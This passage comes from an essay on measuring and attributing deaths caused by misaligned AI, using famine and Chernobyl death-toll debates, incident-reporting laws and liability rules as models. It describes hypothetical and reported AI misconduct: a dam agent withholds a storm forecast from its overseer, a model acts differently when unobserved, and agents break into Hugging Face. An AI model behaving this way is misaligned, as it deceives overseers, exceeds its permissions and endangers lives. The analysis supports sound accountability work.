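The lowest of these estimates uses the official statistics without correction. The demographer Judith Banister calculated that, if the official death rate of 10.8 per thousand in 1957 was normal, the official rates for the next four years imply just over 15 million excess deaths. But local offices had failed to register many deaths, both in 1957 and during the famine. When Banister rebuilt the population figures to allow for this, her estimate rose to 30 million. If offices miss one death in three every year, the true excess is one and a half times the recorded excess, and it is larger still if they miss a greater share during a famine.

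According to Mirsky's *Review of Yang Jisheng's "Tombstone"*, the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng concluded that 36 million people starved in the famine. The Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old* reaches the same figure from population figures. On its earlier trend, China would have had 711 million people by 1962, but it had 659 million. The difference of 52 million includes children who were never born because of the famine, and subtracting them leaves 36 million deaths.

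The historian Frank Dikötter puts the toll at "at least 45 million", in a passage quoted by Econlib (2011). Ó Gráda (2011) explains in *Great Leap into Famine* that Dikötter started with the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of 32.5 million, the highest that specialist demographers had proposed, and raised it because reports in party archives gave more deaths than the local histories Cao had used.

Ó Gráda mainly objects to the normal death rate of 10 per thousand that Dikötter assumed. China's death rate just after the 1949 revolution was probably about 25 per thousand, and Ó Gráda doubts that any government could have cut it to 10 in less than a decade. If this one did, it had saved over 30 million lives before the famine began. Assuming a low normal death rate therefore raises both the famine's estimated toll and the estimated number of lives saved before it, but Dikötter does not give the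 government credit for those lives.

In a country of 650 million people, a small change in the baseline death rate greatly changes the estimate of excess deaths. Raising the baseline by one death per thousand removes about 3.3 million deaths from a five-year excess. If the normal rate was 15 per thousand rather than 10, and total deaths stay the same, an estimate of 45 million excess deaths falls to about 29 million. China's official death rate for 1960, the worst year, was about 25 per thousand. Using the death rate from the years just after the revolution as the baseline would wrongly show no excess deaths in 1960, when millions starved.

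Some writers reject the high estimates. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?* argues that the evidence is unreliable because it comes from Deng Xiaoping's government, which had turned against Mao's policies. Songlin Yang, in *Telling the Truth*, questions the household registration data behind the tallies. Both are right to check the sources, but doubts about the data do not by themselves support a low toll, because known gaps in registration left deaths uncounted. The demographers' range of 18 to 32.5 million seems better supported than either 15 or 45 million.

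Ó Gráda also explains that the argument is so heated because famines are nearly always blamed on somebody, and people treat the number of deaths as "a measure of guilt". Someone estimating deaths from an AI system will be under similar pressure from the system's critics and its developer. As with the pandemic estimates, the best protection is to publish the baseline, the results under alternative baselines, and any correction for unrecorded deaths. Lost births need a separate line because they are not deaths.

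### The Soviet famine and the question of intent

Historians of the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 disagree less about the toll than about whether Stalin intended the deaths. In *Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe*, Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues (2015) estimate 3.9 million excess deaths in Ukraine and, separately, 0.6 million lost births. They reconstructed the population year by year from three Soviet censuses and from records of births, deaths and migration, according to the Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Population Losses (Gallery)*. The historian Stanislav Kulchytsky puts the toll in Ukraine at 3.2 million.

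Estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union run from just under 6 million to the 8.7 million given in the Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Demographic Research*. The same page gives 3.3 million deaths for Russia, which had more than three times as many people as Ukraine. The famine killed an estimated 13% of Ukraine's population and 3% of Russia's. These estimates differ widely, but few people would change their verdict on Stalin if they accepted a different one.

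The historian Robert Conquest argued in a 1986 book that Stalin organised the Soviet famine of 1932-33 as "a conscious act of genocide", in the words of the London Review of Books' *The Harvest of Sorrow*. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006) reject this in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, after working in the Soviet archives. They found no order to starve anyone, and no hint of one in the most secret papers. They did find that the government cut the grain it demanded from Ukraine's peasants from 5.8 to 3.8 million tons, reduced grain exports from 4.8 to 1.8 million tons, and issued 35 secret decisions that sent small amounts of food to the countryside. They also question how officials could have carried out a policy of starvation without knowing about it.

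Davies and Wheatcroft nevertheless hold Stalin more responsible than anyone else. They call his refusal to seek foreign grain "a crime of omission" and attribute it partly to a shortage of foreign currency and partly to his unwillingness to admit failure. In 2003 Conquest wrote to them that he did not believe Stalin had inflicted the famine on purpose. He argued that Stalin could have prevented it but instead put other Soviet interests first.

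Wheatcroft told the World Socialist Web Site (2023) that he and Davies had thought their 2004 book on the famine resolved many of the disputes. It didn't, partly because the two sides mean different things by intent. Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, accepts most of the archival findings but says that Davies and Wheatcroft recognise intent only when killing is the sole aim of an act. English judges have used a wider test, based on whether death was a natural consequence of the act and whether the person foresaw it. Stalin exported grain during the famine and stopped starving peasants from leaving Ukraine. Ellman thinks he must have foreseen that some would die, which would make him guilty of mass murder rather than just manslaughter.

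Ellman also argues that Stalin wanted some, but not all, of the peasants dead. In a February 1933 speech, during the famine, Stalin quoted Lenin's line that those who do not work shall not eat. Ellman reads the cuts in grain demands as an admission that there was no more grain to take. He may be right, and this shows how little can be inferred about a motive from a decision. Davies and Wheatcroft make the same point about Stalin's refusals to send grain to a starving region. Stalin may have thought the towns would starve otherwise, or wrongly believed that the peasants had hidden grain, or wanted them to die.

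In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) studied the famine using data on many provinces instead of Stalin's papers. Among provinces that had produced similar amounts of grain per person, the government took more grain and more people died where more of the population was ethnically Ukrainian, including in Russia and Belarus. The size of the harvest did not explain which provinces suffered most. They calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92% lower.

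This is strong evidence against the view that bad weather and a lot of farmland alone explain the deaths in Ukraine, but weaker evidence of a plan to kill. A government that distrusted Ukrainians, and so took more of their grain to control them, would produce the same pattern. The 92% measures the effect of the bias, so it would be the same whether Stalin wanted the deaths or didn't care about them.

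A record of deaths from AI should therefore keep the toll and the judgement of intent in separate entries, so that people who dispute one can still use the other. The entry on intent should also specify whether "intent" means aiming at the deaths or only foreseeing them. The clinic's agent, for example, aimed for a low alert count. Even if tests showed that it could predict the patient's death, they would not show that her death was its goal. Misalignment as defined here doesn't require the death to be a goal.

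### Chernobyl and deaths predicted from a dose

By mid-2005, researchers had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation from the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, nearly all of them among rescue workers, according to WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005). Estimates of the eventual toll are far higher because radiation also causes cancers that look like any others, so researchers can identify very few of the people it kills.

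The news release gave the Chernobyl Forum's estimate that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the Chernobyl accident. The Forum is a group of UN agencies and governments. Hong Kong Observatory's *How many people died and how many more are likely to die* breaks this figure down into about 50 emergency workers, 9 children with thyroid cancer and 3,940 predicted deaths among 600,000 heavily exposed people. The release's opening sentence does not mention that the figure covers only those 600,000.

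*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, a 2006 briefing by Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, presents this alongside predictions for larger groups. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for how harmful each kind of radiation is. The collective dose, in person-sieverts, is the average dose multiplied by the number of people. Dividing the predicted deaths by the collective dose gives a rough risk per person-sievert.

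| Group | People | Average dose | Collective dose | Predicted deaths | Deaths per person-sievert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst zones | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 39,600 | 4,000 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus residents of other contaminated areas | 6 million | 14 mSv | 84,000 | 9,000 | 0.11 |
| Most of Europe | 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 285,000 | 16,000 | 0.06 |

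The first two figures do not conflict, because the second group includes the first. The estimate of 16,000 covers a far larger population but is based on a lower assumed risk, and its 95% interval is 6,700 to 38,000.

Critics of the UN's figure estimated more deaths. *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006), commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament, predicted 30,000 to 60,000. Fairlie later estimated 40,000, which WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, explains as a collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts multiplied by a risk of 0.1 per sievert. That dose is about 1.4 times the one Cardis and colleagues used, and the risk is about 1.8 times theirs. Together, these two differences account for the whole gap between their estimate of 16,000 deaths and Fairlie's 40,000.

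Estimates of the dose have also changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* reports that the UN's older figures for the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe total 556,000 person-sieverts, while its 2008 figures total 319,000. At a risk of 0.1 per person-sievert, that revision alone would lower the toll from about 56,000 to 32,000.

All these predictions use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Under this model, a tiny risk to hundreds of millions of people adds up to thousands of deaths. Over 20 years, the average European received about 0.5 mSv from Chernobyl and about 20 mSv from natural sources. If doses as small as 0.5 mSv did no harm, most of the deaths predicted outside the contaminated areas would not occur. The Ecologist's *Chernobyl* quotes a US scientific committee's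 finding that the evidence is compatible with anything from a reduced risk at low doses to twice the assumed risk.

More years of data won't settle the Chernobyl death toll. Cardis and colleagues expect several hundred million cancers in Europe from other causes by 2065, and think national statistics are unlikely ever to reveal the additional cancers caused by the accident.

Suppose tests suggest that a chatbot's medical advice raises a heavy user's yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. A million people use it heavily, so the predicted toll is 100 deaths a year. A billion others use it a hundredth as much. If risk is proportional to use, the advice kills another 1,000 people a year in this group, but if light use is harmless, it kills none of them. A study of death records would probably not detect those 1,000 deaths among the millions of users who die each year anyway. Anyone who publishes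 such an estimate should state who it covers, how much each group used the system, and what risk it assumes for light users. They should also label the estimate "predicted", and nobody should add it to a count of deaths that investigators have traced.

### Iraq and the deaths that were not violent

In October 2006, Gilbert Burnham and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* that Iraq had had about 655,000 excess deaths since the US-led invasion of March 2003, with an interval of 393,000 to 943,000. In 2008, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an estimate of 151,000 violent deaths, with an interval of 104,000 to 223,000, from the Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraq's government ran with the World Health Organization. The first figure includes deaths from every cause and the second only violent ones, though journalists often set them side by side.

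| | *Lancet* survey | Family Health Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Households interviewed | 1,849 | 9,345 |
| Violent deaths | 601,000 | 151,000 |
| All excess deaths | 655,000 | No published estimate |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year, before and after the invasion | 5.5 and 13.3 | 3.2 and 6.0 |

Comparing only violent deaths narrows the gap slightly, but the *Lancet* survey's figure is still four times the Family Health Survey's. In the Family Health Survey, violence explains only about a third of the rise in the death rate. The whole rise, applied to 27 million people for a little over three years, implies roughly 250,000 excess deaths. Its researchers raised the violent toll by about half to allow for deaths that families had not reported. Applying the same correction to all deaths would give nearly 400,000 excess deaths. That figure is shaky because people forget older deaths, which makes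 the death rate before the war look too low and the excess too high.

Both surveys have weaknesses. The *Lancet* team visited only 47 neighbourhoods, and each violent death in its sample stood for about 2,000 in the country. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research criticised Burnham for refusing to release basic details of his method. Interviewers for the Family Health Survey could not safely reach about a tenth of their neighbourhoods, so the researchers estimated deaths there using a count based on press reports. Families may also have hesitated to describe a killing to government staff. The Family Health Survey's larger sample and fuller disclosure make its figure of 151,000 the better estimate of violent deaths, but it is a poor estimate of all the deaths the war caused.

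AI disasters will produce the same confusion. If a misaligned agent shuts down a city's water treatment, an explosion at the plant might kill 40 people, and contaminated water might kill another 600 over the following months. One newspaper could report 40 deaths and another 640, and both could call them "deaths caused by AI". Investigators should report both figures with their definitions and expect indirect deaths to outnumber direct ones, as they did in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

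### Omissions and deaths from policy

Stalin's critics count deaths from things he did and from things he failed to do. Ellman makes rough estimates for both.

| Decision | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing foreign aid and not importing grain | Omission | 1.5 million deaths |
| Stopping peasants from leaving the worst areas | Act | 150,000 deaths |
| Exporting 1.8 million tonnes of grain | Act | Loss of food for over 5 million people for a year |

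If the exported grain could have saved 5 million people, the three rows add up to more than the famine's whole toll, which Ellman puts at almost 6 million. The rows overlap because either imports or a halt to exports could have fed the same person. As with the ambulance system, each row estimates how many people a different decision might have saved, so the rows should not be added together.

Economists have tried to measure the effect of single policies more carefully. Hiroyuki Kasahara modelled China's famine with 1959 grain exports held at their 1957 level, and found that the increase in exports explained 12% of the excess deaths. The increase in the share of grain that the government took from peasants explained about 60%. Like the comparison with an aligned substitute, this method changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, so nobody has to decide whether Mao was ignorant, reckless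 or cruel.

Omissions are harder to count because they have no natural limit. Many foreign governments, for example, could also have sent grain to Ukraine. For AI systems, the duty to act should come from a document written before the deaths, such as a contract, a law or the developer's own policy.

Suppose a company's medical chatbot talks patients out of going to hospital, and 80 of them die. The company had a fix ready after the first 30 deaths, and its own policy required it to release urgent fixes within a day, but it waited three months. The system's behaviour caused all 80 deaths, and the company's delay caused about 50 of them. Those 50 are already among the 80, so the toll is 80. Suppose another 500 people died in a country where the company had chosen not to offer the chatbot, and a better version might have saved them. The company had no duty to sell it there, so those deaths don't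 belong in the toll. A report that includes deaths from omissions where there was no prior duty should give the totals with and without them.

### The same rule for rival systems

People often use a broader rule to count deaths under a political system they dislike than under their own. Ellman sees this danger in the debate about genocide. He would not convict Stalin of genocide for the Ukrainian famine under a strict reading of the UN's Genocide Convention, because the evidence that Stalin specifically intended to destroy Ukrainians as a group is too weak. Some scholars prefer a looser definition, under which it is enough that a ruler should have known the likely result. Stalin was guilty by that definition, but Ellman writes that the countries responsible for the Atlantic slave trade and for the 1990s economic sanctions against Iraq were guilty too. Anyone who uses the looser definition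 to convict Stalin has to accept its other results as well.

The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen did the same with excess deaths in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). After independence India had no famine comparable to China's, but in the 1980s its ordinary death rate was 12 per thousand against China's 7. In a population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million more deaths a year than at China's rate. At that pace India would pass Banister's estimate for the Great Leap Forward in about eight years. A famine that a government brings about differs from poverty that it fails to end, so the comparison doesn't show that Indian democracy was as deadly as Mao's campaign. But anyone who excludes India's deaths on that ground must also exclude the deaths that China's ordinary poverty caused.

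Comparisons between AI developers can go wrong in the same way. Suppose lawsuits blame one company's chatbot for 10 deaths, and a population study estimates that a rival's caused 200. The second chatbot may be more dangerous, or its toll may be higher only because no one has done a population study of the first. To compare the two, researchers need to study both in the same way, with the same baseline and the same treatment of omissions, and divide each toll by the chatbot's number of users.

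The rule also applies to comparisons between AI systems and people. A critic who blames a triage system for every death that a perfectly aligned system would have prevented should also blame a human triage team for every death that an equally skilled team with no bad habits would have prevented. Developers make the opposite mistake when they count all the lives their system saves but only the deaths that a court has attributed to it. Investigators can guard against both mistakes by writing the counting rule before they know which system they will apply it to, then trying it on a system they are inclined to favour.

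### What can be tested on a model but not on a dictator

The comparison with governments is limited because historians learn about a ruler's intentions mainly from archives and orders. They cannot test whether Stalin would still have refused to send food in 1932 if he had been convinced that the peasants had no hidden grain. Investigators can run nearly that test on a model by correcting the suspected belief and resampling. The closest Soviet equivalent is the study by Markevich and colleagues, which treats many provinces as repeated trials of the same government. But they could not choose where Ukrainians lived, so other differences between provinces might explain some of the result.

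Archives have one advantage over a model's logs. Stalin's officials wrote their secret papers for one another, and Davies and Wheatcroft rely on this when they argue that a starvation policy would have left traces. A model, by contrast, may respond differently when it detects a test. Mythos 5's answers, for example, changed when it was told that operators would not read them. Ellman warns that a missing document proves nothing if someone could have destroyed it or if the order was never written down, and this applies to logs as well.

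Governments are also made up of people who know different things. Ó Gráda thinks Mao and other leaders learned how bad the famine was "rather late in the day", because they depended on local officials whom nobody monitored properly. He distinguishes their "culpable ignorance" from knowingly starving millions. A company that deploys an AI system resembles a government in this way more than the model does. Rerunning the model cannot show what the company's executives knew about a dangerous flaw, so investigators have to find that out as historians do, from emails, minutes and test reports, and by checking who received them and when.

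The Soviet archives still existed when historians gained access to them about sixty years after the famine, but an AI model may be gone within minutes unless its developer is required to keep a copy.

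## Setting the standard of proof and stating the verdict

Investigators who have the model, the logs and the company's emails still have to decide how sure they must be before they blame misalignment, and how to word the verdict. Lawmakers and forecasters have written rules for similar decisions. A hypothetical disaster helps to compare these rules.

A power company uses an AI agent to run a dam's gates. The developer trained the agent to keep the reservoir high, which generates more electricity, but instructed it to release water before storms. One evening, with heavy rain forecast, the agent plans to keep the gates shut and leaves the forecast out of the summary it sends to the duty engineer. She approves the plan. The dam collapses overnight and 1,400 people die. Months earlier, the company's managers had ignored a test result showing that the agent held back water before storms. A government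 inquiry calls the agent's plan the main cause.

### What the incident laws cover

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report every "serious incident". The definition includes any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, and companies have criticised its terms as vague (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission considers an indirect causal link enough, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. The dam collapse would therefore qualify even though the engineer approved the agent's plan before the collapse. The reporting deadline runs from when the provider establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This low threshold suits the purpose of reporting, which is to warn authorities early about dangerous patterns (European Commission, *Draft Guidance Article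 73 AI Act*, 2025).

The duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for those. The amendments were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate deadlines, with ten days to report a death, or a reasonable suspicion that the model caused one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

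California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is narrower. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Two of the law's four kinds of incident matter most here:

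- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." One death is enough, but the law doesn't define loss of control.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder.

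The second definition mixes several causes. Help with a weapon is usually misuse, and a criminal might have ordered an unsupervised cyberattack. Evading control comes closest to misalignment, but a misaligned system can kill without evading anything. The power company could have switched its agent off or opened the gates by hand at any time, so its lawyers could argue that nobody lost control.

"Materially contribute" is also a looser test than but-for causation. It resembles the "contributes to" standard that the US Supreme Court declined to read into a drug law in *Burrage*. But the definition excludes information that people could have found in much the same form elsewhere, so it gives the same result as the but-for test for the poisoner who had the same recipe in a library book.

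The amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has almost identical definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that it happened, or of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it did. Large developers can still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

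California and New York require little information about why a model acted as it did. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. If it first blames a faulty setup and later finds misalignment, as Anthropic did with its 2026 incidents, the first explanation could remain on the official record.

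One incident has already shown how these laws differ. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the attack as evidence that developers should have to share more information. The attack was reportable in the EU, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) warns that future incidents may not be.

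### When a court can presume the cause

A mistaken report to a regulator does little harm, but a mistaken order to pay compensation does much more. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), therefore still requires claimants to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product, so a company would find it hard to argue in the EU, as OpenAI does in California, that its chatbot is only a service.

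The claimant's task is easier than it sounds, because courts must presume some of these facts in certain situations:

- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- They presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".
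- They presume either or both if proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The EU's top court had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017 the court let judges use serious, specific and consistent evidence to infer that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling could be particularly useful for AI, because every copy of a model has the same parameters, so rerunning one copy provides evidence about the rest.

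In the dam case, the families would first show that the agent held back water to keep the reservoir high. A collapse is typical of that defect, so the court would presume the causal link, and the developer would have to show that the dam would probably have failed anyway. Under the directive, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce liability, so the developer would owe the same amount despite the engineer's approval and the managers' inaction. A victim's own fault can reduce liability, so the clinic patient's lie might lower her family's compensation.

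The directive does not require claimants to prove misalignment. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that couldn't read a weather forecast would fail that test, and so would one that disregarded the forecast. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. A death from an entirely new form of misalignment might therefore go uncompensated, but it should still be counted as a death caused by misalignment.

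| Law | Required link to the death | Does it separate misalignment from other causes? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Direct or indirect, and at least reasonably likely | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | "Causing" a death, or a risk of materially contributing to many | Partly, through "loss of control" and evading control |
| Product Liability Directive | The defect caused it, though a court may presume so | No |

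A legal presumption determines which party loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it adds no evidence about what happened. A database that uses court judgments should therefore record whether the court found the causal link proven or presumed it.

### Three forecasting questions and one disaster

Forecasters face the same problem when they decide whether an event counts. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* copies a question by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini about harm within three days. Under its criteria, the primary cause depends on who is at fault. For example, a bridge collapse counts if an AI system designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design, but if an engineer who knew the system was fallible reviewed and signed off on it, the fault is the engineer's.

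The second question, Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It requires an official report, or a credible article from a major news organisation, stating that the "use or misuse" of an AI system was a primary cause. Humans may share responsibility, but the report can't attribute the deaths solely to human error. Gradual harms, such as a recommender system that worsens mental health, count only if an investigation links a specific number of deaths to the system.

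The third is Manifold's rogue-AI question, which excludes risks that operators knew about and ignored, and deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool. The question requires at least a million deaths, but the table leaves out that minimum so that only the rules on causation matter.

| Version of the dam disaster | Was misalignment a cause? | Carlini | MIT | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
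| As described | Yes | No, the engineer signed off | Yes | No, the managers knew |
| Nobody reviewed the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the managers knew |
| Nobody reviewed it and no test had revealed the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A saboteur ordered a well-behaved agent to keep the gates shut | No | Probably not | Yes | No |

None of the questions gives the same answers as the misalignment column. Carlini's rule excludes the original disaster because the engineer signed off, even though the summary the engineer saw left out the forecast. The rogue-AI rule excludes it because of something the managers had read months earlier. The MIT question also counts sabotage. That is reasonable for a question about whether people will blame AI, but it means the market price of 73% is not a forecast about misalignment. One trader expected AI weapons alone to kill more than 1,000 people, and most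 of those deaths would be intended.

Some questions set an even higher standard. The one in FutureSearch's *Will AI fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals* requires broad consensus among researchers, governments and international bodies. It also resolves to "no" if AI remains "broadly beneficial", so the dam's victims might not change the answer if AI was saving enough lives elsewhere.

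The writer of a question about deaths from misalignment could instead name a panel in advance and ask it only whether it is more likely than not that at least 1,000 of the dead would have survived if an equally capable system without the misaligned disposition had been in place.

### Choosing a threshold

"More likely than not" is only one possible threshold, and the right one depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that misalignment caused the deaths, F the cost of blaming it wrongly, and M the cost of missing it. Blaming misalignment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not blaming it has an expected cost of p × M. Blaming it is therefore the cheaper choice when:

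p > F / (F + M)

| Decision | Assumed costs, F to M | Threshold | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 1 to 9 | 10% | Possible |
| Order compensation | 1 to 1 | 50% | More likely than not |
| Send someone to prison | 10 to 1 | 91% | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The last ratio comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Courts don't put an official number on reasonable doubt, and the other ratios are only illustrations.

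A regulator might need different thresholds for different decisions about the same system. Even a 10% chance that the dam's agent is misaligned justifies an investigation, because if the regulator misses the misalignment, copies at other dams will go on holding back water. The regulator should want stronger evidence before switching off a misaligned hospital triage system that still saves 80 lives a year, because those lives could be lost if the decision is wrong. It should also want a plan for what will replace the system.

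The threshold applies to the whole claim, so investigators have to multiply the probabilities of its parts, as in the clinic case, including the probability that the system was misaligned.

When the purpose is to count deaths, it is usually better to add up probabilities than to apply a threshold. Suppose there are 100 separate deaths, each with a 40% chance of having been caused by misalignment. A more-likely-than-not rule counts none of them, much as the relative-risk-of-two rule can reject every claim. Adding the probabilities gives an expected toll of 40. But if all 100 deaths involved the same model, and the only doubt is whether that model was misaligned, the true toll is either 100 or zero. A report should then give both numbers and their probabilities, since the true toll can't be 40.

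### Grades from medicine and accident investigation

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient rarely have enough data for a precise probability. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its drug-safety programme, give them six categories instead. The table summarises these, with a suggested equivalent for AI.

| Category | For a drug | For an AI system |
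|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it subsides when the patient stops the drug. If necessary, restarting the drug brings it back. | Removing the suspected motive stops the behaviour, restoring it brings the behaviour back, and nothing else explains the death. |
| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and stopping the drug helps. | Removing the motive greatly reduces the behaviour, and other explanations are unlikely. |
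| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain the reaction. | The log fits misalignment, but a mistake or an illness could also explain the death. |
| Unlikely | The timing is wrong and something else is a plausible explanation. | Removing the motive changes nothing, or the behaviour came too late to matter. |
| Conditional | Doctors need more data and are collecting it. | Investigators have not finished the reruns. |
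| Unassessable | The information is inadequate and nobody can add to it. | The log or the model no longer exists. |

Doctors seldom restart a drug that may have nearly killed someone, because doing so is dangerous. Investigators can restore a model's suspected motive in a rerun without endangering anyone. This should make strong grades easier to reach for the motive than for the death, so investigators should grade the two separately. The grades don't correspond to fixed probabilities, and one assessor may call a finding "probable" that another calls "possible", so a report should give a rough percentage beside each one.

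The NTSB's accident reports state a probable cause followed by contributing factors, so investigators don't have to attribute a crash to a single cause. But readers remember the first line, and in the Tempe report that line left out the automated system. When a death involves an AI system, the verdict should always describe the system's behaviour, even if the system did exactly what its developer intended.

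### A report template

The template below combines these ideas and applies them to the dam. All the figures are invented.

| Item | What to record | The dam disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Definition used | Whose intent is the standard, and the document that states it | The developer's written instruction to release water before storms |
| Evidence on motive | Reruns with and without each suspected cause | The agent kept the gates shut in 88 of 100 unedited reruns, in 85 with the storm forecast repeated in plain words, and in 14 with the electricity target removed |
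| Baseline | What replaces the system, and from when | An aligned substitute from 6 p.m., with the same forecast and the same engineer |
| Causal test | Which test, and the result | But-for. The substitute opens the gates in 86% of cases, and the dam then holds in 95% of flood simulations |
| Other causes | Human conduct, misuse and background conditions | The engineer's approval and the managers' inaction were also but-for causes. The logs show no sabotage |
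| Range of deaths | The total, minus those who would have died anyway | Of the 1,400 dead, 60 to 150 would have drowned even in a controlled release. That leaves 1,250 to 1,340 |
| Confidence | A figure and a grade for each finding | Misaligned: 90%, probable. An aligned system would have prevented the collapse: 82%, probable. Both: 74% |
| Who investigated | Who ran each test, and who could block publication | A government inquiry. The developer ran the reruns, and a university repeated a tenth of them. Nobody had a veto |

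The 82% is 0.86 × 0.95, and multiplying it by the 90% chance that the agent was misaligned gives 74%. The verdict could then read:

"The agent kept the gates shut against its developer's instructions, probably because training had rewarded a high reservoir. There is about a 74% chance that this misalignment caused the collapse. If it did, it caused between 1,250 and 1,340 of the 1,400 deaths. The collapse also required the engineer's approval, which she gave without seeing the forecast, and the managers' failure to act on a known fault."

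This would be enough for a regulator to act or for a civil court to order compensation, but not for a finding beyond reasonable doubt. A database that adds up expected deaths could enter about 950, 74% of the range's midpoint. A newspaper should not report that figure as the death toll, because misalignment did not kill 950 people in any version of events.

### Lost evidence

If the flood destroyed the dam's computers, or the developer deleted the model, the right grade is "unassessable". Investigators sometimes write "no evidence of misalignment" instead, which is true but sounds as if they had ruled misalignment out. A database should list these deaths separately, because otherwise a company could improve its record by destroying evidence.

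The law gives this evidence some protection. As part of its reporting duty under *Article 73* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Product Liability Directive lets a court presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that deleted the model before anyone sued could argue that it had nothing to disclose. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to keep each deployed version, with its logs, for a fixed number of years.

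### Companies that investigate themselves

The AI Act requires the provider itself to investigate a serious incident, as Taylor Wessing notes. Anthropic's revised assessment shows that a company can correct a verdict that favoured it, but outsiders could not have corrected that verdict without the same access to the models.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, on organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. But checking whether a system is safe is a different job from finding out why it killed people. An auditor who had approved the dam's agent would also have a reason to blame the engineer, so a separate body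 should investigate after a death.

### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described historical events to people and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told the ending judged it to have been more likely from the start than the others did. Investigators of a disaster know how it ended, so a decision that looked ordinary at the time can look reckless or sinister to them.

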